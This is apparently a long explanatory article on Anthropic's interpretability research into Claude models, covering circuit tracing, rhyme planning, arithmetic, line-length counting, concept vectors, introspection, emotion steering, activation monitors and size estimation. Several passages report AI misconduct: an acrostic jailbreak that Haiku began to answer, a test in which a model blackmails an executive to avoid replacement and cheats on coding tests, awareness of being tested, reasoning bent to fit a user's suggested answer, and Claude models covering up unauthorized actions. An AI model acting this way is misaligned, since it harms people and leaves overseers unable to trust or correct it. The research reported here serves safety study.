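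Haiku also inferred a diagnosis that its prompt did not mention. The prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check. Haiku suggested visual disturbances, and features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active. When the team suppressed these features, Haiku instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile duct disorders also represented in the graph.

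### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku activates features for possible rhymes before it starts writing a line of verse. Because Haiku writes one token at a time, they had expected it to compose the line freely and look for a rhyme only at the end. After a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token, before the first word of the second line.

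These features affected the whole line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the words leading up to the rhyme changed too, and Haiku wrote a line that ended naturally in "habit". They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems. Haiku ended its line with that word 70% of the time, usually in a sentence that led up to it. In the "grab it" poem, intervening in the same way at any token other than the newline didn't change the final word.

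The result is surprising because training only rewards the model for predicting the next token. But the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan.

One test hid a request for bomb-making instructions in the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block". Haiku did not plan the word "bomb" in advance. Separate paths in the graph supplied its letters, and no feature combined them into the idea of a bomb until Haiku had written the word. Haiku then began to comply and refused only at the start of the next sentence. A check for harmful intent that runs before the model answers could miss a meaning that the model has not yet put together.

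### Two routes to a sum

To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses several paths in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer and activates a feature for sums near 92. Another uses only the last digits. It activates a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. Together the paths give 95. Haiku correctly added all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, while the research model, whose addition features were less precise, scored 98.6%.

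Ameisen and colleagues call the features that match pairs of inputs "lookup table" features, and a short argument shows why the network needs an intermediate step of this kind. Before the threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly has a value of the form $h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b)$. It follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

A feature that detected sums of 5 would need a positive input for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If each number contributes separately to the input, the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same total, so at least one of them would be positive too, and the feature would also be active for that wrong sum. A feature therefore can't detect a sum in one step from the separate numbers.

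When the team suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as expected if separate paths compute them. The 8 is harder to explain. It matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

Haiku reuses the lookup features in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The 6-and-9 feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the team replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998. The 6-and-9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where an interval of about 39 minutes began at minute 6.

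When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph contains no such procedure. Another problem required Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it got this number by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers changed the suggestion, Haiku changed its reasoning to reach the new number. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how it works inside.

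### Features shared across languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature that is active in every language therefore doesn't necessarily matter equally in each.

The team could change the operation, the word and the language separately. Synonym features taken from an English prompt made Haiku give a synonym in whichever language it was using. Features for "hot", also from English, made it give the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features in the first few layers that detect the language changed the language of the answer. The switch to synonyms started to work at about four times the features' normal activation in all three languages. This similarity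 suggests a shared mechanism, but the strength required suggests the team found only part of it.

To see how common such sharing is, they translated paragraphs on many subjects and, for each pair of translations, divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. Overlap was low at the beginning and end of the network and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in the smaller model, especially between languages with different writing systems. Shared features still tended to connect more directly to English words than to words in other languages. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size, and training data could account for part of the difference.

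### Concepts formed in fine-tuning

The training data for Haiku's transcoder, unlike that for Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs, included fine-tuning data. The transcoder had features for harmful requests that were active mainly in conversations. Transcoders trained only on pretraining data had very few features related to refusal.

Features for particular dangers, such as software backdoors, are active in ordinary text and feed into the features for harmful requests. Based on these connections, Lindsey and colleagues think that Haiku learned about many kinds of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning combined them into one broader category.

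Fine-tuning also seems to have given Haiku a tendency to say it doesn't know. In conversations, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar people or known answers suppress them. Haiku therefore says that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to guess the sport of "Michael Batkin", a name it doesn't recognize. Activating the "known answer" features made Haiku name a sport for Batkin.

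This helps explain one kind of false answer. When asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. His familiar name partly suppressed the "can't answer" features, even though Haiku lacked the answer. Suppressing the "known answer" features eventually made it decline. The explanation is incomplete, because activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan.

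### The missing layer numbers

A cross-layer transcoder has a group of features for every layer with an MLP, so Anthropic's graphs of Haiku contain information about its depth, but the published presentation omits most of it. *Circuit Tracing* lists sample features from the research model under layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, but labels Haiku's sample features "First layer", "Mid-layer" and "Final layer".

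In the companion paper, a node's height in the graph shows the length of the longest path to it from the prompt's tokens, not its layer. Lindsey and colleagues also merge the errors from all layers into one node per token, so readers can't count layers by counting error nodes. The graphs do imply a minimum depth, because features only affect features in later layers. A chain of ten features therefore requires at least ten layers. This minimum is probably far below the real number of layers, because cross-layer features shorten the chains. In one graph for the 18-layer model, the average path from prompt to output had only 2.3 steps.

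The cost of training a transcoder would reveal more. With $n$ features, a model of width $d$ and $L$ layers, the encoder has $nd$ parameters and the decoder has about $L/2$ times as many. Training normally takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so for $T$ tokens the total is

$$C \approx 6\,T\,n\,d\,(1 + L/2).$$

Ameisen and colleagues estimate 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers and a width of 2,304. The formula gives 3.9 × 10²⁰ with 2 million features and 1 billion tokens. For Haiku, they publish the number of features and tokens but not the number of operations. With that number, a reader who knew either Haiku's width or its depth could have calculated the other.

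The 18-layer model's specifications can't be used in place of the numbers missing for Haiku. For example, its first layer has no MLP, and neither paper indicates whether Haiku shares this design.

### Capital letters as separate tokens

The papers contain more detail about the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. In one test, the research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The tokenizer represents "DAG" as a "Caps Lock" token followed by lowercase text, so the token the model had to predict was "dag".

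Lindsey and colleagues confirm that Haiku's tokenizer also has two capitalization tokens. According to Anthropic's later study of line length, one of them capitalizes the first letter of the next token and takes up no space in the text. The tokenizer can therefore encode "Aluminum" as a capital marker followed by the token for "aluminum". This saves room in the vocabulary, because a word and its capitalized form can share a token, but each marker lengthens the sequence the model has to process.

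In the line-length study, tokens average about 4.5 characters, with a median of 4. These figures don't reveal the size of the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary usually produces longer tokens, but the average also depends on the text and on how the tokenizer treats spaces and capitals.

### How Haiku counts characters

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict where a line will end, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains, although it receives tokens of varying length and can't see the page. Anthropic first published a study of this ability in October 2025. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that Haiku usually predicted the breaks correctly by the third line.

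The model starts counting the characters in a line in its first layer, layer 0. One attention head there, L0H1, attends to the previous newline for about the first four tokens of a line and indicates a count of 5 to 20 characters. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens and starts from an estimate of 40 characters, about eight tokens of five characters each. It lowers the estimate if those tokens are short and raises it if they are long. Other heads do the same over different ranges. Five heads in layer 0 together account for 93% of the variance in the count, and eleven heads across layers 0 and 1 account for 97%.

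Haiku represents the count along a twisting curve, traced by its average activations for counts from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95% of the curve's variance. Ten features cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, and two or three of them together locate a position on it.

A curve makes it easier to compare the count with the width of the line. Suppose a model placed both numbers on a circle, with count $i$ at angle $i\alpha$ and width $k$ at angle $k\alpha$. An attention head could rotate the count by $m\alpha$ and multiply the vectors, which would give

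$$\cos\big((i + m - k)\,\alpha\big).$$

This is highest when $i = k - m$, so the head responds when $m$ characters remain. If the model stored each number as a length along a single direction, their product would be proportional to $ik$, which keeps rising as $i$ grows and doesn't mark the end of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate Haiku's curve in this way, although the curve is more complicated than a circle. Before the rotation, the directions for matching counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Within one of these "boundary heads", the similarity rose to nearly 1 for counts slightly below the width. Several heads use different offsets, and their combined output shows how many characters remain.

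Near the end of the network, Haiku compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. It represents the two quantities there in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. The team used such a boundary to rank real tokens by how likely a line break was to follow. A random token followed by a break ranked above a random token without one 91% of the time.

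Interventions support this account. In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. By replacing the six-dimensional part of the activations with its average for another character count, the team could change whether Haiku broke the line. They also inserted "@@", which marks positions in files that list code changes. Some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and Haiku became much less likely to predict the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

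The study gives more architectural detail than the March papers. Layer 0 has at least five attention heads, and one later layer has at least three. Gurnee and colleagues number the early layers but give later positions as fractions of the model's depth. They place the features that detect the end of a line about a third of the way through and the final comparison at about 90%. Giving both a number and a fraction for the same layer would have revealed Haiku's approximate depth.

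Haiku's skill at the task doesn't reveal its size either. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compared open models on the same kind of text and found that size alone does not determine how well they predict line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny models can predict them with enough context.

The curve is another reason not to treat the number of features as the number of concepts, since ten features here describe one quantity. Gurnee and colleagues say that breaking a curve into features imposes a "complexity tax" on the explanation, though they needed the features to find the curve. Their first attempt, which used probes without features, failed because they didn't know which quantities to look for.

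### Prompts the method can't explain

Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they present are successes, and even in those, the attribution graphs capture only a small fraction of what Haiku does. The findings therefore show that Haiku can plan a rhyme or combine two facts, but not how often it does.

Many of the method's failures involve attention. Because the method freezes attention patterns, its graphs show the information that a head moves but not why the head attended to that position. Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the option for 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt but omitted the key step of recognizing 1945 as correct.

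Anthropic has since addressed part of this problem. By the time of the line-length study, the team could attribute a head's attention to pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. For a boundary head, the leading pair was a feature for a current count of 35 to 50 characters and a feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters. That result helped the researchers find the curve.

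Error nodes can also hide the computation. Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused it, but the team couldn't trace the refusal to its source because nearly all the nodes on the disguised text were error nodes. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when an answer depends on suppressing them, as Haiku's answer about Michael Jordan does. The team found the suppressed "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

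Features are less general than their labels suggest. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Larger transcoders produced even narrower features. A box marked "say Austin" in a diagram represents a group of features that researchers assembled by hand.

### Does the substitute work like the model?

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately but compute it differently. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the 18-layer model and its corrected substitute. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The graphs are therefore useful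 for proposing mechanisms, and are more reliable across a few layers than across many.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a small logical network, whose workings the researchers knew, in which cross-layer transcoders replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones. The output was still correct, but the intermediate steps were missing. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this replacement.

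The Dallas example shows why they would. Suppose a model computes Texas in one layer and uses it to compute Austin in a later one. A transcoder could represent this with a Dallas feature and a Texas feature. But a Dallas feature that writes to both layers could reproduce both outputs alone, and the penalty would be lower because only one feature would be active instead of two.

This makes the direct connection from Dallas to Austin doubtful. Lindsey and colleagues interpret it as a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning, but the transcoder might have created it. The Texas step is harder to dismiss because the bias removes intermediate steps, and because replacing Texas with California changed Haiku's answer.

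Preliminary evidence suggests that the objection also applies to real models. The same researchers found that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behavior. Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged that merging the repeated Copenhagen features could hide real interactions. They still preferred cross-layer transcoders because the graphs were easier to read and left less of the computation to error nodes. On one prompt, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61 and per-layer ones 0.37 on a stringent measure of how much of the output the features explained.

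Other groups have repeated the method on open models. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. Comparing several kinds of substitute on the same prompt can show which traced steps depend on the substitute used.

Researchers may eventually be able to trace circuits without substituting transcoders for the model's neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoders outperformed neurons on interpretability and completeness, but research in 2026 found that plain neurons can describe circuits just as sparsely, which challenges that advantage. Lindsey and colleagues themselves doubted that cross-layer transcoders would be the best tool in the long run.

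## Concept vectors, probes and neurons in later Claude models

Training a transcoder for a whole model takes a lot of computing power, and the features it learns may not include the one a researcher needs. In much of its work on later Claude models, Anthropic has instead chosen a concept in advance and looked for the direction that represents it.

### Subtracting averages and training probes

The simplest such direction is a concept vector. Researchers average the model's activations on text about the concept, then subtract the average over comparable text about other things:

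$$v_c = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} h_\ell(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} h_\ell(b).$$

Here $h_\ell(a)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for text $a$, set $A$ contains the texts about the concept, and set $B$ contains the others. Suppose a model of width 3 has the activation vector (5, 1, 3) after the request "Tell me about bread", and averages (5, 1, 1) after the same request about other words. Subtracting the average cancels whatever the requests have in common and leaves (0, 0, 2) as the concept vector for bread.

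Other differences between the two sets don't cancel. If the texts about bread were also more cheerful, the vector would point partly towards cheerfulness. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* by finding the main directions along which Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations varied on emotionally neutral text and removing those directions from their vectors.

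A probe learns its directions from labeled examples instead. A common kind, logistic regression, takes an activation vector $x$ and gives label $k$ the probability

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,w_k \cdot x + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{\,w_j \cdot x + b_j}}.$$

Training adjusts the directions $w_k$ and offsets $b_k$ to raise the probability of the correct labels. The probe will use anything that separates the examples, including incidental patterns in how the researchers wrote them.

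Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting record of a character's emotional state by training a probe to recognize 15 emotions in dialogues where the characters sometimes hid their feelings or talked about something else. On dialogues held back from training, the probe was right 39 to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotion. The team suspected that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. High accuracy on held-out examples is weak evidence that a probe has found a concept if those examples came from the same source as the training data.

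### Can Claude report an injected concept?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), first published in October, Jack Lindsey used concept vectors to test whether Claude models can report on their own activations. He made a vector for each of 50 words by taking the model's activations on the request "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracting the average activations for 100 other words. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one. A trial succeeded only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the word, and then named it correctly.

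Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, or roughly ten of the 50 trials at that setting. Picking the best of many settings probably inflates this figure somewhat. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because none of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

Lindsey tested whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes by asking it 20 unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The injections did not produce more yes answers. He also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought because that was the easiest way to steer the conversation towards the injected word. For this test, he changed the prompt to invite the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of trials.

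The ability depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. The model may also have invented many of the details in its successful replies. The experiment can confirm that the model detected and named the concept, but not that the concept felt "overly intense", as the model wrote in one reply.

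In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When asked afterwards, the model usually called the answer an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" while the model read the sentence, it more often said that it had meant the answer, and made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the answer had no such effect. So the model's judgment about its answer depends partly on activations from before the answer, not just on rereading the text.

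Opus 4.1 detected injected thoughts best when Lindsey injected them about two thirds of the way through the model. For the planted answers, the best layer was slightly past halfway, and the two-thirds layer did not work. He concludes that the model probably uses several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to introspect.

Lindsey ran these tests on nine production models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but among the others, more capable models did not reliably do better at detecting injected thoughts. Training after the base stage made a large difference. The base models he tested often reported thoughts that hadn't been injected, and none detected real injections more often than it reported false ones. He also tested unreleased "helpful-only" versions, which share a base model with the production versions but are trained to minimize refusals. Some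 older models did better in this form, apparently because their production versions tended to avoid the task. A low score for an older Claude may therefore reflect how Anthropic trained it to respond rather than what its network can represent.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues made vectors for 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it, and averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions from each emotion's average. Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

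The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation and not just to emotional words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the team raised the dose in the prompt from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in later layers, while early layers showed no clear difference. Similarly, early layers responded to the emotion word in both "feeling" and "not feeling" versions of a sentence, but by the late layers only the "feeling" version still activated the vector.

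To find out whether the vectors affect behavior, the team used them to steer the model during tests of misconduct. In one test, an AI assistant learns that a company will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, the model has to write code that passes tests no honest solution can pass. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail and how often it cheated on one of the coding tasks. Steering strength is a fraction of the typical length of the model's activation vectors.

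| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate", 0.05 | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate", 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm", 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm", 0.05 | 66% | 100% |

These results are good evidence that the directions matter, because a random disturbance to the model would not be expected to raise misconduct in one direction and abolish it in the other. But the directions don't control good behavior in a simple way. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, and steering towards "calm" made the model more sycophantic in a separate test. The influence also wasn't always visible in the model's writing. When the team steered towards "desperate" in the coding task, the model cheated more often while its reasoning stayed composed.

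The blackmail results come from an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version was so aware of being tested that it never blackmailed anyone in this scenario. The results show that the vectors can influence a model closely related to the released one, but they don't show how often the released model would have behaved this way.

The team found no sign that the model keeps a constant record of how the assistant feels. The vectors track the emotion relevant to the current passage. Sonnet 4.5 uses one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and a nearly perpendicular set for the other speaker's, and both sets work the same way when the speakers are two invented characters instead of a user and an assistant. The vectors probably formed during pretraining, when the model learned to predict characters of all kinds.

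Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the base model with its post-trained version. Post-training raised the activity of vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" just before the assistant's reply, and lowered that of "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". These changes were larger in later layers. The shifts on neutral and emotionally difficult prompts were closely correlated (0.90), so post-training seems to have changed the assistant's general tone rather than its response to particular situations.

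This comparison assumes that each direction means the same thing before and after post-training. In support, the team cites an observation that representations are stable across post-training, from the Sonnet 4.5 system card, the testing report Anthropic published with the model. OpenAI's persona study made a similar assumption when it used an SAE trained on the GPT-4o base model to steer the chat model.

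### Translating activations into text

Concept vectors and probes can only find what researchers think to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that takes an activation vector and writes a description of it in ordinary language. Like an SAE, it compresses the vector and tries to rebuild it, but the compressed form is a passage of text:

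$$x \;\to\; \text{text} \;\to\; \hat{x}.$$

One language model, the verbalizer, writes the text. Another, the reconstructor, predicts the original vector from that text alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, and reinforcement learning trains them together to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. If the verbalizer leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't restore it, so training favors descriptions that contain more of the information in the activations.

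This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. The two models could in principle develop a private code, in which odd word choices carry information that a human reader would miss. A verbalizer could also add plausible details that don't harm the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For example, they mentioned a user's gender or occupation when the model could have inferred it from context.

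Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The team checked the main findings with other methods. Awareness of testing had already made the blackmail scenario useless on the final version of Sonnet 4.5. Detecting unspoken awareness helps a developer judge whether good behavior in a test would continue outside it.

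The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a way to read activations that takes less compute. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. The J-lens averages these matrices over many positions in text into one linear map per layer, which turns an activation vector into a list of words. Anthropic's October 2026 update describes an improved version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version was better at finding the intermediate facts that models use in their reasoning, such as Texas when a model reasons from Dallas to Austin. The J-lens also gave researchers a new way to study neurons.

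### Neurons judged by what they write

An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i(h)\, w_i.$$

The activation $a_i$ changes with the text, but the vector $w_i$ that the neuron adds to the residual stream is fixed. Most earlier studies judged a neuron by the passages that activated it. Shone and Dunlap, in the Anthropic Fellows Program, used the J-lens to read the vector each neuron adds.

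One example is a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in response to two unrelated questions, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

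The sign of the activation also matters. In many recent models, each neuron multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i \cdot h)\,(u_i \cdot h).$$

If the gate's value is 2 and the other factor is −3, the activation is −6, and the neuron adds $w_i$ with its direction reversed. The "John" neuron promotes the word through negative activations, so someone who looked only at its largest positive activations would see text on which it has little effect.

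Shone and Dunlap also tested two other reasons for avoiding neurons. They found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, although researchers had thought that each layer might use its own coordinates. Facts do seem to be spread over many neurons, since many of them usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still follow how the model recalls it.

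Cammarata bases his argument on a wider set of networks. He thinks roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, and he estimates that about 7% have two related functions and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Earlier studies found neurons much less interpretable. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

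Part of the change may come from better tools. One neuron in Qwen responds to the Titanic, but it seemed to respond to several unrelated things when studied with a tool that looked only at preceding words. In many of those cases, the next word was going to be "boat". Architecture may matter too. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network, with newer design features but the same size and training data. Nearly all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, whereas almost none had been interpretable before.

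The percentages also depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He treats this as one job with offshoots, but a stricter judge could count two or three. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on a single score. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), adds that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they activate.

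### Reconciling the results with Claude 3 Sonnet

In the 2024 test, written explanations predicted Claude 3 Sonnet's SAE features better than its neurons. This doesn't directly contradict the newer results, because Templeton and colleagues compared features with neurons, whereas Cammarata estimates how many neurons are interpretable at all. Most neurons could have a recognizable function and still be harder to predict than features, especially since SAE features, unlike neurons, are trained to be active on few tokens.

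The methods could account for more of the gap. The 2024 test scored explanations of when a neuron was active, so a neuron like the one for "John" would have scored poorly even if its effect on the model was always the same. If Sonnet's neurons were gated, combining their positive and negative activations could also have made two clear functions look like one confused one. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether they were gated, which makes the published result harder to interpret.

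It is also possible that Claude 3 Sonnet's neurons really were less clean than those of newer models. The strongest evidence for neurons comes from open models such as Qwen and Llama, and Cammarata's experiment with InceptionV1 suggests that design choices can greatly affect how clean neurons are. Repeating the 2024 comparison on Sonnet, with positive and negative activations separated and an explanation of what each neuron writes, would show how much of the gap the old method caused.

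In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful, which is a separate question from whether they are clean. They selected neurons in open models by reading what activates them and what they add. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. DeepMind's team had found the same weakness in SAE features. Neurons did better at steering, roughly matching trained methods without additional training. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning indicated that the new behaviors reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining, much as OpenAI had argued for the toxic persona in GPT-4o.

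### From complete explanations to monitoring

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. A year later, Lindsey gave several reasons for Anthropic's similar shift.

One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how it reaches an answer. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Lindsey cites, the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, a monitor that reads the model's text will miss more of it, and developers need one that reads the activations.

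Another reason is that Anthropic now has misconduct to explain. Claude models have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model represented when it acted, and which parts of its situation influenced it. They may learn more about this from a vector for one relevant concept than from a map of millions of features.

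Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Unlike an explanation, a monitor can be useful if it catches many cases of misconduct with few false alarms, even if nobody knows how the model computes the pattern it detects. But a monitor that is reliable on known cases may not be reliable on new kinds of misconduct, as the emotion probe's failure on ordinary documents illustrates.

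### Less about architecture, more about training

These later studies disclose even less about architecture than the SAE and transcoder papers did. A concept vector has one entry for each dimension of the residual stream, so publishing one would reveal the model's width. Anthropic publishes words, similarities between vectors and effects on behavior, which can all be reported without revealing the width. The emotion study gives steering strength relative to the typical length of the activations, which also hides their absolute scale. A natural language autoencoder has no dictionary of features whose size might hint at the width, and its two parts start as copies of the model, so their size is undisclosed too.

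Layer depth is reported only as a fraction of the model's total depth. Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion vectors at 14 evenly spaced layers in a central portion of Sonnet 4.5. The model therefore has at least 14 layers, and presumably many more, but this minimum rules out almost no plausible design for a large model.

Research on neurons would be harder to publish without revealing details of the architecture. Shone and Dunlap label the "John" neuron "L28 n2760". From that label alone, a reader could infer that Llama has at least 28 layers and at least 2,760 neurons in one of them. A list of such labels for a Claude model would give useful lower limits on its depth and MLP width, unless Anthropic renumbered the neurons.

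The later studies reveal more about training. Lindsey's introspection experiments confirm that Anthropic keeps helpful-only versions of its models, built on the same base models as the versions it sells. Sofroniew and colleagues also searched transcripts from Sonnet 4.5's reinforcement learning for passages that activated the emotion vectors. The "frustrated" vector was active when a graphical interface didn't respond as expected, and the "panicked" vector was active when a user account the model was supposed to promote to moderator turned out not to exist. These excerpts show that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on tasks in which it operated software through a screen, as well as on role-play. The team chose the excerpts for their emotional content, so they don't show how much of the training such tasks made up.

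## Calculating or measuring a model's size from outside

An outsider can try to determine an undisclosed model's size by calculating from numbers its developer has published or by measuring the model through its API, the interface that lets customers' programs send it prompts. For GPT-4, the calculations rule out few possible sizes. Measurement has given exact widths for several other OpenAI models, but no exact parameter counts.

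### The parameter formula

A layer of the textbook design holds about $12d^2$ parameters. A dense transformer, which uses all its parameters on every token, therefore has about

$$P \approx 12\,L\,d^2$$

parameters if it has $L$ layers. OpenAI published the design of GPT-3 in 2020, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The formula gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion, and the official figure is 175 billion. Most of the difference comes from the table that turns tokens into vectors, which the formula leaves out.

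Newer designs depart from the factor of 12. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, count the parameters in one layer of a Llama-style model as roughly

$$(2 + 2r + 3m)\,d^2.$$

Here $m$ is the number of MLP neurons divided by the width, and $r$ is below 1 if attention heads share some of their matrices. With $r = 1$ and $m = 8/3$, the factor is 12 again. Llama 3 8B has $r = 1/4$ and $m = 3.5$, so its factor is 13. Its 32 layers of width 4,096 hold 7.0 billion parameters, and its input and output tables bring the total to about 8.0 billion. The simpler formula gives 6.4 billion, which is a fifth below that total.

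A mixture of experts causes a much larger error. Suppose each layer has 16 experts the size of a textbook MLP and uses two of them per token. The layer then has $4d^2 + 16 \times 8d^2 = 132d^2$ parameters, of which a token uses $20d^2$. A dense model with the same depth and width has $12d^2$ per layer, so someone who knew both dimensions exactly could still be wrong about the total by a factor of eleven.

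### What GPT-4's published numbers allow

Gao and colleagues read GPT-4's activations five sixths of the way through the network. If that fraction is exact, the number of layers is a multiple of six, but every multiple fits equally well, including 60, 66, 72, 96 (as in GPT-3) and 120.

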